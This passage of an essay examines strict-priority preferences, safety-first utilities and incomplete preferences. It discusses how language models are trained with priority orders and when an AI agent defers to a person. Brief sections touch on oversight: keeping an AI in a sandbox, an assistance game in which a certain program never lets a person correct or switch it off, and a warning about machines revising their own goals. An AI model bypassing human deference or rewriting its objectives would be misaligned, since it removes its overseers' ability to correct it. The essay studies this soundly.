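Under Safety First, A is better. We can describe each plan as a 1% chance that he dies and a 99% chance of something else. Under A, the something else is a safe outcome. Under B, it is a gamble with a 1 in 99 chance of death, which adds another 1% to his overall risk (0.99 × 1/99 = 0.01). Independence lets us remove the 1% that the plans share, and Safety First then ranks A's safe outcome above B's gamble, however good the gamble's other outcomes are. When two plans are equally safe, removing the shared risk leaves only safe outcomes, and we compare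 those by ordinary expected utility.

This gives a utility of (0, u) to a safe outcome whose ordinary utility is u, and (−1, 0) to the disaster. Plan A scores (−0.01, 10) and plan B scores (−0.02, 60).

For sequences of events, Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness, the condition that past events don't change which continuation is better. Suppose the rest of the day is safe with probability s and has a second entry of m. Putting a safe event e in front of it gives

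(s − 1, s × r(e) + γ(e) × m),

where r(e) is the reward for e and γ(e) is a positive multiplier on what follows. For example, if practising in the morning has a reward of 3 and a multiplier of 1, and the rest of the day has s = 0.9 and m = 5, then the whole day scores (−0.1, 7.7). The morning adds only 2.7, because a disaster in the afternoon would cancel its reward. Any day that contains the disaster scores (−1, 0), however well it began.

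An agent that maximises a single reward in a finite environment never needs to choose its actions at random. If it discounts future rewards, some policy that takes a fixed action in each state is best from every starting point. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that lexicographic problems have such a policy too, but problems with a constraint on an average may not. The pianist who wanted as much music as possible while keeping her average for friendship at 4 or more does best to practise all day with probability 0.6 and visit all day with probability 0.4, which averages 6 for music and 4 for friendship. If friendship had strict priority, she would always visit. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, which lexicographic preferences satisfy and constraints violate.

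Their theorem doesn't directly cover the safety problem, the case where it matters most. The proof assumes that every multiplier on the future is below 1, but in their safety utility the multiplier on the first entry is exactly 1, because a disaster counts in full however late it comes. If the number of steps is limited and the agent knows how many remain, we can still reach the same conclusion by finding the best action at the last step, then at the one before it, and so on.

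### When a large weight is enough

A designer may not need two numbers to make an agent choose plan A. She can add the reward to the probability of survival multiplied by a weight w. A then wins if

0.99w + 10 > 0.98w + 60,

which is true whenever w is greater than 5,000. In general, if there are finitely many plans, she can divide the largest difference in reward by the smallest non-zero difference in safety, and any weight above the result picks the plan that a strict order would pick.

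Such a weight may still misrank other plans. Suppose plan C is as safe as B but has a reward of only 10. A gamble that gives A with probability ε and C otherwise is safer than B by 0.01ε, so the strict order ranks it above B. The weighted sum gives the same ranking only if w is greater than 5,000/ε. If the chance of A is one in a thousand, w must be above 5 million. No finite weight works for every ε. Skalse and Abate's result about strict priority depends on the same problem. But the misranked gambles do no harm if the designer only wants the agent to find A.

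In some problems where the choices vary continuously, no finite weight gives even the same best plan as a strict order. Suppose the pianist leaves her friend alone for t minutes while she practises. Practice has a reward of 1 per minute, and the risk to him is t²/1,000,000. If his safety takes strict priority, she doesn't leave him at all. With a weight of w on the risk, the weighted sum is highest at t = 500,000/w, which is 100 minutes for a weight of 5,000 and 1 minute for a weight of 500,000. Raising the weight shortens her absence but never reduces it to zero, because the first few seconds carry so little risk.

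A designer also has to choose the weight before she knows every situation the agent will meet. A weight of 10,000 is large enough for safety to decide between A and B, but not between two plans whose safety differs by 0.001 and whose rewards differ by 50. A strict order avoids this problem and, unlike a constraint, doesn't require her to specify an acceptable risk. A constraint with a minimum survival probability of 98% selects B, a minimum of 99% selects A, and a minimum of 99.5% leaves the pianist with no acceptable plan. A strict order selects A without needing a minimum.

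### The trouble with small risks

Nearly everything we do slightly changes the chance of something terrible. Smith's example is a short drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend. Suppose the drive has a one in 10 million chance of killing somebody and staying at home has none. Driving then scores −1/10,000,000 on the first entry and staying at home scores 0, so a strict order rules out the drive, even if it would relieve a million headaches. If staying at home carries some risk too, the safer choice ranks higher, regardless of the headaches.

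If the pianist gave her friend's safety strict priority, her music could affect her choice for Saturday only if two plans left her friend in exactly the same danger. Huemer considers a donor who gives artistic masterpieces strict priority over improving lives that are barely worth living. Almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece with enough training, so the donor should give only to art. Improving those lives would matter only as a means to producing masterpieces.

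If she instead applied the priority only to outcomes that are certain, it would never affect what she does, because no donation is certain to produce a masterpiece.

Huemer proposes giving the higher good a large finite weight W and counting a probability p of losing it as p × W. If a life weighs as much as 10 million headaches, the risk to life from the drive to the pharmacy is exactly as bad as one headache, so the drive is worth making if it relieves two. A billion headaches then outweigh a life. Defenders of strict priority reject that conclusion, but it seems easier to accept than a rule that forbids such drives, especially since nobody will ever have to choose between a life and a billion headaches.

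### Thresholds and slack

Some researchers keep the order of priorities but make it less strict. Zoltán Gábor and two colleagues proposed in 1998 that an objective should count only up to a threshold, so options that reach it are compared on the next objective. If the pianist sets the threshold at 98% survival, A and B tie on safety, and B wins on reward.

This lets lower priorities matter, but it brings back the difficulties of constraints. Suppose the threshold is a 98.5% chance that her friend survives, which A exceeds and B falls short of. If she tosses a coin to choose between them, her friend's chance of survival is exactly 98.5%, so the toss meets the threshold, and its average reward of 35 beats A's 10. She therefore does best by letting a coin toss decide how safe her friend is, although strict priority was appealing because it made such gambles unnecessary.

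Setting the threshold for each act separately creates a different problem. Suppose she allows herself anything that adds less than 1% to the risk. An hour's practice in the morning adds 0.6%, and so does an hour in the afternoon. Each is acceptable whether or not she does the other, but together they add about 1.2%, which is over the threshold. Huemer argues that two independent acts that are each right can't be wrong when combined.

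She could reply that the afternoon hour is acceptable only if she skipped the morning one. Huemer tests this reply on criminal trials. Suppose a society sets a limit on the risk of punishing an innocent person, and its courts convict only when the risk in each case is below a thousandth of that limit. Over millions of trials, the combined risk will far exceed the limit, so almost no criminal justice system would be permissible. If jurors count only the risks from their own verdicts, the standard of proof in a trial will depend on which juries they have served on before.

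Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) gave each objective some slack, an amount by which it may fall short of its best value for the sake of later objectives. With slack of one percentage point, the pianist can choose B, since B is only one point less safe than A. But suppose she learns of another plan that is 99.5% safe and has no reward. B is now 1.5 points less safe than the safest plan, so she has to switch to A, even though the only change is the addition of a plan she doesn't want.

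If she uses the same slack to compare plans two at a time, her preferences can form a circle. Let plan D be 97% safe with a reward of 110. She prefers B to A and D to B, because each switch gives up only one point of safety for more reward. But D is two points less safe than A, so she prefers A to D. Slack can therefore destroy the transitivity that a strict order guarantees. The risk that slack allows also accumulates, so a 1% risk each Saturday amounts to a 41% risk over a year.

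### Ignoring improbable outcomes

Another reply is to ignore outcomes that are improbable enough. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), by the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach, argues that strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations, and Smith builds on its approach. If we ignore every outcome with a probability below one in 5 million, we no longer consider the possibility of a death on the drive to the pharmacy, so the headache counts again.

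Smith shows that which outcomes we can ignore depends on how we divide them up. Suppose my friend takes one of 10 million identical pills, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. If "my friend takes a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its probability is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million, and we can ignore all ten. If each painkiller is also a separate outcome, we can ignore every outcome, and there is nothing left to calculate. Lee-Stronach avoids this by ignoring an outcome only if it is improbable compared with the most likely one, but dividing the outcomes differently can still change which ones we ignore.

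Smith proposes to ignore abnormal outcomes, which are those that would need a special explanation, and to weight the rest by their probability. A fatal accident on a short drive is abnormal because it would need an explanation such as failed brakes or a driver who lost consciousness. Picking a poisoned pill at random from the pile isn't abnormal, because nothing needs explaining if one pill comes up instead of another. Dividing an outcome into parts doesn't make the parts any more abnormal, so the answer no longer depends on how we describe the pile.

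The proposal solves the problem of division, but its treatment of large numbers is hard to accept. On Smith's definition, a death on at least one of several drives is only as abnormal as the least abnormal of the possible accidents, however many drives there are. A company that plans a billion short drives, each with a one in 10 million chance of a death, should expect about a hundred deaths. If each accident is abnormal enough to ignore, so is the outcome that at least one happens, even though that is practically certain.

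### Where ties are common

Strict priorities work without modification when options often tie on the first objective. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest using them to keep an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment. If most of the system's possible actions can't affect the walls of the sandbox at all, those actions tie on the first objective, and the system can use the second to choose among them. The researchers admit that objectives nobody would ever trade off may be uncommon in practice.

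Some philosophers hope to find ties by giving strict priority to a rule about intentions, such as never intentionally harming an innocent person. An agent could know she has no such intention even when she isn't certain what her actions will cause. Huemer replies that people may not be certain of their own intentions. He adds that someone who intends to harm a particular person may be unsure whether that person is innocent, so the rule still has to specify how probable innocence must be for it to apply.

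Learning from experience makes exact ties even rarer. Suppose two plans are both 98% safe, and a program estimates their safety by simulating each a thousand times. Each plan will produce about 20 disasters, but the two counts will match only about 6% of the time. When they differ, a strict order chooses between the plans based on a chance difference and ignores their rewards. A designer who sorts individual outcomes into safe and unsafe, or answers into right and wrong, gets far more ties than one who compares estimated probabilities.

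### Strict priorities in training language models

*SPA* (2025) treats training a language model to be harmless first and helpful second as a lexicographic problem. It concludes that perfecting harmlessness before turning to helpfulness is infeasible, so it approximates the order by training the model on pairs of answers chosen to reflect it.

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, apply an order of priorities to each answer separately. They first train several specialist models, each for a different objective, and then train a student model to imitate them. The student writes several answers to a maths problem, and the program checks each answer against the objectives in order. The specialist for the first objective the answer fails to meet then corrects it. If the order is correctness, reasoning quality, then conciseness, a wrong answer goes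 to the correctness specialist however long it is, and only a correct, well-reasoned answer can go to the conciseness specialist. No specialist corrects an answer that passes every check.

An answer fails the check on correctness if it is wrong, even if all the other answers are wrong too. It fails the check on a continuous measure, such as length, if it does worse than the average answer to the same problem.

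A specialist in conciseness might still shorten a correct answer in a way that makes mistakes more likely. The program therefore represents each specialist's correction to the next-word probabilities as a direction. If a lower-priority correction points partly against a higher-priority one, the program removes the opposing part. In a simplified two-dimensional case, if the conciseness correction is (2, −1) and the correctness correction is (0, 1), the program removes the −1 and leaves (2, 0).

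They tested the method on a model with about 30 billion parameters, using problems from three mathematics competitions. The table shows how much of the best specialist's improvement over the original model each method kept. The random version uses the same specialists but assigns them to answers at random. The last row is Liu and colleagues' weighted sum of normalised rewards, which weights correctness 25 times as heavily as each of the other rewards.

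| Method | Correctness | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order, with opposing parts removed | 103% | 103% | 47% |
| Priority order only | 95% | 97% | 44% |
| Random specialists | 30% | 47% | 73% |
| Weighted sum, 25:1:1 | −32% | −2% | 91% |

The percentages exaggerate the differences, because the best specialist raised accuracy only from 71.1% to 74.4%. Keeping 30% of that gain instead of 103% lowers accuracy by between two and three points. With equal weights, accuracy under Liu and colleagues' method fell much further, to 55.9%, as the answers became far shorter. Raising the weight on correctness to 25 brought accuracy back to 70.0%, so a larger finite weight prevented most of the loss.

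The random version shows that it matters which specialist corrects which answer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the order, because it also sends answers to specialists in areas where those answers are already good. A better test of the priorities would still match specialists to an answer's faults, but in a different order.

With four specialists and five objectives, the method kept about 90% of the gains in correctness and in the soundness of the reasoning. Scores on the next two objectives, checking the work and reasoning efficiently, ended slightly below the original model's. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that strict routing can leave later specialists with too few answers to correct. This is a practical version of the objection about small risks. Comparing answers with their group's average makes the shortage worse, because some answers usually fall below the average however good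 they all are. If half of the answers independently fail each of three such checks, only one in eight passes all three. Jang and colleagues also describe the method as a local heuristic. It corrects one answer at a time and doesn't guarantee that the finished model reaches the best possible accuracy before other objectives are considered.

*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write research proposals. It calls its rewards lexicographic, but its formula does not follow a lexicographic order. A judge model checks each proposal against nine criteria. Five are primary, such as feasibility and a sound method, and four are secondary, such as writing and length. If a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number it meets out of all nine.

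Under this formula, a proposal that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones earns 7, while one that meets all five primary criteria earns only 5. If the first proposal met one more primary criterion, its reward would drop from 7 to 4. This could easily affect training, because after one round of feedback the trained model's proposals met an average of about 3.2 primary criteria in the paper's evaluation, just below the point where the reward drops. The secondary criteria also stop counting once a proposal meets four primary ones, so they can't break ties between such proposals.

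A single number could have ranked the proposals properly. If each primary criterion earned five points and each secondary criterion earned one, the proposal that now earns 7 would earn 19, and any proposal that meets all five primary criteria would earn at least 25. There are only four secondary criteria, so together they could never outweigh a primary one. But this reward would still not give primary criteria strict priority on average. If a change to the model made its proposals meet an average of 0.1 more primary criteria and 0.6 fewer secondary ones, the average reward would fall, although a strict order would favour the change.

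## What should an agent do when neither option is better?

A strict order of priorities ranks every pair of options, but the pianist may not rank practice (P) against a visit (V) at all. A program that plans her Saturday still has to put something in her calendar. Some decision theorists argue that nobody should have gaps in their preferences, because other people could exploit those gaps.

### Trading down

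Suppose the pianist plans to visit her friend and has a free train ticket. She prefers the visit with the ticket (V+) to the visit without it (V), but she can't rank practice (P) against either. A neighbour offers to take over the visit and the ticket so that she can practise. She doesn't prefer V+ to P, so she may accept. Later the neighbour offers to hand back the visit but keep the ticket. She doesn't prefer P to V, so she may accept again. She is then going to visit her friend again, but she has given away the ticket for nothing.

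If she buys the ticket back, the neighbour can begin again, so this is a kind of money pump. It works less reliably than the one in the first section. Someone whose preferences form a circle prefers what she gets at every swap, whereas the pianist merely has no objection to each one. To show that her preferences are irrational, the argument needs several premises:

1. When she prefers neither of two options, she may take either.
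2. What she may take now doesn't depend on what she turned down earlier.
3. She knows from the start which offers are coming.
4. It is irrational to end up, knowingly, with something worse than she could have kept.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has given the most extensive argument of this kind. His later arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity use completeness, so they depend on this one.

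Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, points out that she can avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She may still swap V+ for P, but when the neighbour offers V, she keeps P because she has already given up V+, which is better than V. Sami Petersen has developed this reply into a formal rule that protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

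The rule never leaves her stuck, as long as she can always keep what she has. She could get stuck only if she held something worse than an option she had turned down. She never accepts such a thing, and she can't end up in that position later by refusing a better offer. She would refuse a better offer only if it were worse than something she had already turned down. By transitivity, what she holds would then be worse than that earlier option too, and she would never have accepted it.

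The drawback is that she has to take the past into account. If two people with the same preferences both hold P, but only one of them gave up V+ to get it, then only the other may swap P for V. Gustafsson accepts the principle that only what can still happen matters, which rules this out. The principle is attractive because people often stick with something just because of what they have already put into it, even when another option would be better from now on. But the pianist doesn't rank V above P, so she loses nothing by letting the past decide between them.

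She could also plan ahead. Before the first swap, she can see that she might end up with V+, P or V, and she can rule out V because V+ is better. If she plans to end up with P, she has to stick to the plan when the neighbour returns, even though she won't prefer P to V. If she doubts that she will stick to it, she can keep V+. But planning doesn't help with offers she couldn't foresee, whereas remembering what she turned down does.

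Finally, she could deny that the loss shows any irrationality, since each swap was reasonable. This reply is convincing if something changed between the swaps. Someone who leaves a well-paid law career for philosophy, and later returns to law on a lower salary, may have learned what she wanted. The reply is less convincing if nothing changed and she expected the second offer. Even then, her mistake was to make both swaps, and she could have avoided it without changing her preferences.

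Instead of completeness, many decision theorists require only that the gaps in a person's preferences could be filled without breaking the other axioms. The pianist meets this requirement because she could, for example, rank P above V+, but a person whose preferences form a circle does not meet it.

### Four ways to choose

The program could choose any option as long as no other option is preferred to it, a rule that decision theorists call maximality. In the earlier example, her two utility functions gave P scores of 10 and 6, V scores of 6 and 10, and overtime 0 on both. Maximality therefore excludes overtime but allows both P and V.

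Benavoli and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which allows only options that are best under at least one of the functions. The two rules agree about P and V but can disagree about a compromise between them. Suppose a divided day scores 8.5 under both functions. Maximality allows it, because neither P nor V beats it under both. E-admissibility excludes it, because P is best under one function and V under the other. Yet we could add their average as a third function without changing any of her preferences, and under that average the divided day wins by 8.5 to 8. So E-admissibility can allow different options for people with the same preferences, depending on which functions we use to describe them. This seems a good reason to prefer maximality.

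Maximality still doesn't settle the choice between P and V, so the program might toss a coin. Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that choosing at random is fast, uses few resources and is perhaps fairer. Wang thinks it suits a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not the choice a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre faced between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother.

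Even in small matters, the program has to compare the coin toss with its other options. A toss between P and V has an expected utility of 8 under both functions, so the pianist prefers the divided day to the toss, although she doesn't prefer the divided day to P or to V. The program also has to remember earlier tosses. If it tossed a coin for each of the neighbour's offers, she would lose her ticket a quarter of the time.

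Another rule is to keep to the current plan unless something is better. Bewley made this part of his theory of incomplete preferences. The rule protects her from the neighbour and requires no memory, because she accepts only swaps that improve her position. But the result depends on what is already in the calendar. If practice is the standing entry for Saturdays, the program will never send her to her friend, although she never ranked music above him. If the day is empty, the rule doesn't choose between P and V, because she prefers both to an empty day.

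The remaining possibility is to ask her. She may have a preference that the program hasn't learned. If she has none, the question gives her a chance to form one.

### Waiting for a human

In *Human in the Loop!*, a 2024 chapter that Wang quotes, Chang argues that machines which share our values and choose on our behalf must face hard choices too. When a machine faces one, she writes, it should "halt its processing and await human input".

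This proposal is based on a theory about how people make such choices. When two options are on a par, a person's existing reasons don't settle which to choose, but she can create a new reason by committing herself to one of them. If the pianist decides to be someone who turns up for her friends, her decision gives her a new reason to visit. She can also drift, which means choosing an option without committing herself to it.

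*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman 2021) had already applied this theory to machines. Machine learning needs an objective function that reduces every result to one number, and such a function can't represent parity. Goodman infers that AI can't and shouldn't resolve choices between options that are on a par. A machine also couldn't learn what to do by watching people, because someone facing a hard choice may have no settled preference until she chooses.

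Goodman's main example is a program that estimates each job applicant's chance of doing well. We might want its estimates to be accurate for each sex, so that of the women it scores at 0.7, 70% would do well, and likewise for the men. We might also want good candidates to have the same average score whether they are men or women, and weak candidates too. Suppose these averages are 0.8 for good candidates and 0.3 for weak ones. If a share b of the women are good candidates, the women's average score is

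0.8b + 0.3(1 − b).

Accurate estimates require this to equal b, so b must be 0.6, and the same is true for the men. The program can therefore meet all three conditions only if 60% of each sex are good candidates. Other averages lead to a different share, but the share is always the same for both sexes unless the predictions are perfect. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the conditions conflict in general.

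Goodman concludes that competing definitions of fairness are on a par, and that only people can commit to one. But the proof shows only that we can't have everything we want, and one definition might still be better than another for hiring.

Goodman does accept that once people commit to a definition, they can build it into a machine. The pianist could do the same by telling her program, "When I'm torn, send me to my friend." The program would then not need to halt. But she would be deciding before she knew the details, and might regret the instruction on the day before a recital.

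### Why optimisers miss hard choices

Wang agrees that current AI agents can't recognise hard choices, but thinks Chang and Goodman don't show why. Neither discusses large language models, which can describe a choice as hard and explain what makes it so. Both rely on a theory about responding to reasons, and Wang thinks no machine responds to reasons. They also don't explain why machines need to recognise hard choices, when nobody required this of ordinary computer programs. Wang adds that they make no constructive proposal. This is harsh, since halting is a proposal, but a machine can't halt at hard choices unless it can recognise them.

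Wang's own argument starts from how agents handle several objectives. Some maximise a weighted sum, which gives every option a number, so any two options can be compared. Others calculate a Pareto front and list every option on it. But options can share a front for different reasons. One may be clearly better, as fetching the medicine was better than replaying a scale. Two baskets of fruit can both be on it whether a shopper is indifferent between them or can't rank them. So an agent can't tell from the front which choices are hard, and no later step in these methods identifies them.

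Measuring how undecided an agent is doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that gives P and V a 50% chance each may lack information, or the two may be equally good. Wang regards language models' remarks about hard choices as predictions of what people would say.

Wang explores giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights. If every model scores one option higher, the agent prefers that option. If every model scores the two options equally, the agent is indifferent, and if the models rank them differently, the choice is hard. This applies the idea of preference as agreement between utility functions to the design of a machine. Suppose P scores 8 for music and 3 for friendship, and V scores 3 and 8. One model gives music a weight of 0.55 and friendship 0.45, and the other reverses the weights. The first model then gives P a total of 5.75 and V 5.25, and the second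 gives P 5.25 and V 5.75. A small improvement to the visit (V) doesn't make the choice easy, because its friendship score has to rise above about 9.1 before both models score it higher.

If the weights were 0.51 and 0.49 instead, a friendship score above 8.2 would be enough. The range of weights therefore determines which choices the agent treats as hard. Wang says the range should reflect the permissible trade-offs, but doesn't say how a designer could identify them. The design also has trouble with indifference. Options are equal under both models only if both scores match exactly, so an agent serving the indifferent shopper would conclude that she was torn between the baskets.

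Wang's claim that agents designed as optimisers can't recognise hard choices is too strong, since each of the reward models is an optimiser. What prevents an agent from recognising them is relying on one set of weights, or on none. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants hardly ever confused incomparable options with equal ones when they compared identical gambles, which is some evidence against Wang's doubt that ordinary people could reliably tell the two apart when giving feedback.

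An agent that recognised a hard choice could defer to a person or pick at random. Wang also considers whether it could resolve the choice itself, as people do when they rethink their priorities until they have a preference. No known technology lets machines revise their objectives in this way, and Wang warns that a machine that could do so might come to pursue goals that conflict with ours. The pianist's program doesn't seem to need this ability, because it acts on her behalf and the preference that matters is hers.

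### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

It would help if the program could identify the stage at which her reasons ran out. The "evaluate, commensurate, decide" model of human choice has three stages. First, a person evaluates her options by several standards, such as how kind or how musically useful they are. This can take some thought. To judge whether a visit would be helpful, for example, she has to work out what her friend wants. She then commensurates these evaluations, or combines them into an overall ranking that suits the circumstances, leaving gaps where she can't. Finally, she decides what to do using this ranking, which may be incomplete.

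If her friend has a fever and no medicine, she ranks V above P because his need is urgent. If he is only a little bored, she may rank both V and P above overtime without ranking them against each other. She applies the same standards in both cases but combines them differently, which a fixed weighted sum would not do.

The program can use the model to decide what to ask. If it lacks an evaluation because it has no information about whether her friend is awake, a phone call may settle that. If it has every evaluation and still can't rank the options, more facts about the visit won't help, and it should ask her what matters most today. But her choices alone may not show how she evaluates the options or combines her evaluations. The model also doesn't specify how she decides when there is a gap, so the program still needs one of the four rules.

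### When does a machine have reason to ask?

A program also has to gain something by asking. Benavoli and colleagues study this with an assistance game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others devised. A person has a current plan, P, and the program has an alternative, V. The program can carry out V at once, do nothing, or defer, which means proposing V and letting her accept it or switch the program off. Its only goal is to maximise her utility, which it estimates from her past comparisons.

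Suppose P has a utility of 0, and the program thinks there is a 60% chance that V has a utility of 4 and a 40% chance that it has a utility of −4. Carrying out V has an expected utility of 0.8. If she always knows which option is better, deferring has an expected utility of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, because she will turn V down when it is bad for her. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

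0.6 × 4(1 − e) − 0.4 × 4e = 2.4 − 4e,

so the program should defer as long as e is below 40%. But if it is certain that V has a utility of 4, deferring can only give her a chance to make a mistake. A program with no uncertainty therefore never defers to someone who sometimes errs.

Now suppose that she can't rank P and V, but has to choose whenever the program collects comparisons. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she takes a weighted average of her two utility functions, with weights that vary a little each time. If δ₁ and δ₂ are P's leads over V under the two functions, t is the average weight on the first function and τ is the standard deviation of that weight, then

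chance of choosing P ≈ Φ((tδ₁ + (1 − t)δ₂) / (τ|δ₁ − δ₂|)).

Her choices look more erratic the more the functions disagree. With the earlier scores, P scores 4 higher under one function and 4 lower under the other. If t is 0.55 and τ is 0.1, she chooses P about 69% of the time. When she compares V with overtime, she always chooses V despite the same variation in weights.

A program that assumes she has one utility function will treat the other 31% of her choices as mistakes. If it is also certain of its estimate, it will conclude that P is slightly better and that asking her would only risk an error. It will send her to the piano every Saturday without asking, even though she hasn't settled this choice.

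Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people must be able to say that two options are incomparable. The program can then learn both functions and reject an action only if another is better under both. They prove that, if the person makes no errors, no other action is better than deferring under both functions.

This result is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the program knows both functions and she keeps P whenever V isn't better. Deferring and doing nothing then both lead to P, while carrying out V leads to V, which she can't rank against P. None of the three actions dominates another, so dominance rules out neither asking her nor booking the visit without asking. Benavoli and colleagues say that the program would remain undecided and do nothing, but that doesn't follow from dominance alone. A designer who wants the program to ask has to add a rule telling it to.

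Forced answers weaken a program's reason to defer, but an uncertain program may still have enough reason to do so. In the example where it was unsure about V, an apparent error rate of 30% would cut the value of deferring from 2.4 to 1.2, which is still more than the 0.8 it expects from acting at once. By contrast, a program that kept only its best estimate never deferred in simulations where people had a single utility function and made noisy choices.

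The model also assumes that asking itself doesn't lower utility. If it does, a program with no uncertainty won't consult even a person who never errs, and the uncertain program above would consult such a person only if the loss was below 1.6. The program and the person must also share the same beliefs about the world. If the program knows that the trains aren't running and she doesn't, her decision to accept the visit is a poor guide to what would serve her. Benavoli and colleagues concede that their guarantees fail in this case. The guarantees also don't cover a program that has learned some goal other than her utility.

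### When there is no time to ask

Sometimes asking takes too long. As Wang points out, a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous and pointless. Suppose the pianist's friend is waiting at the station, and the program has to tell him whether she is coming but can't reach her to ask. Saying nothing would be worse for him than either answer, so the program shouldn't halt.

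The program could first look for a way to keep both options open, such as suggesting that he wait in the café for half an hour. If there isn't one, it can follow any instruction she has left for such cases. If she left none, it can toss a coin, unless she would prefer some other option to the toss. It should then record the option it turned down, so that it doesn't accept a worse one later in the day. It should also tell her that it chose by chance, because she might otherwise take the result as advice.
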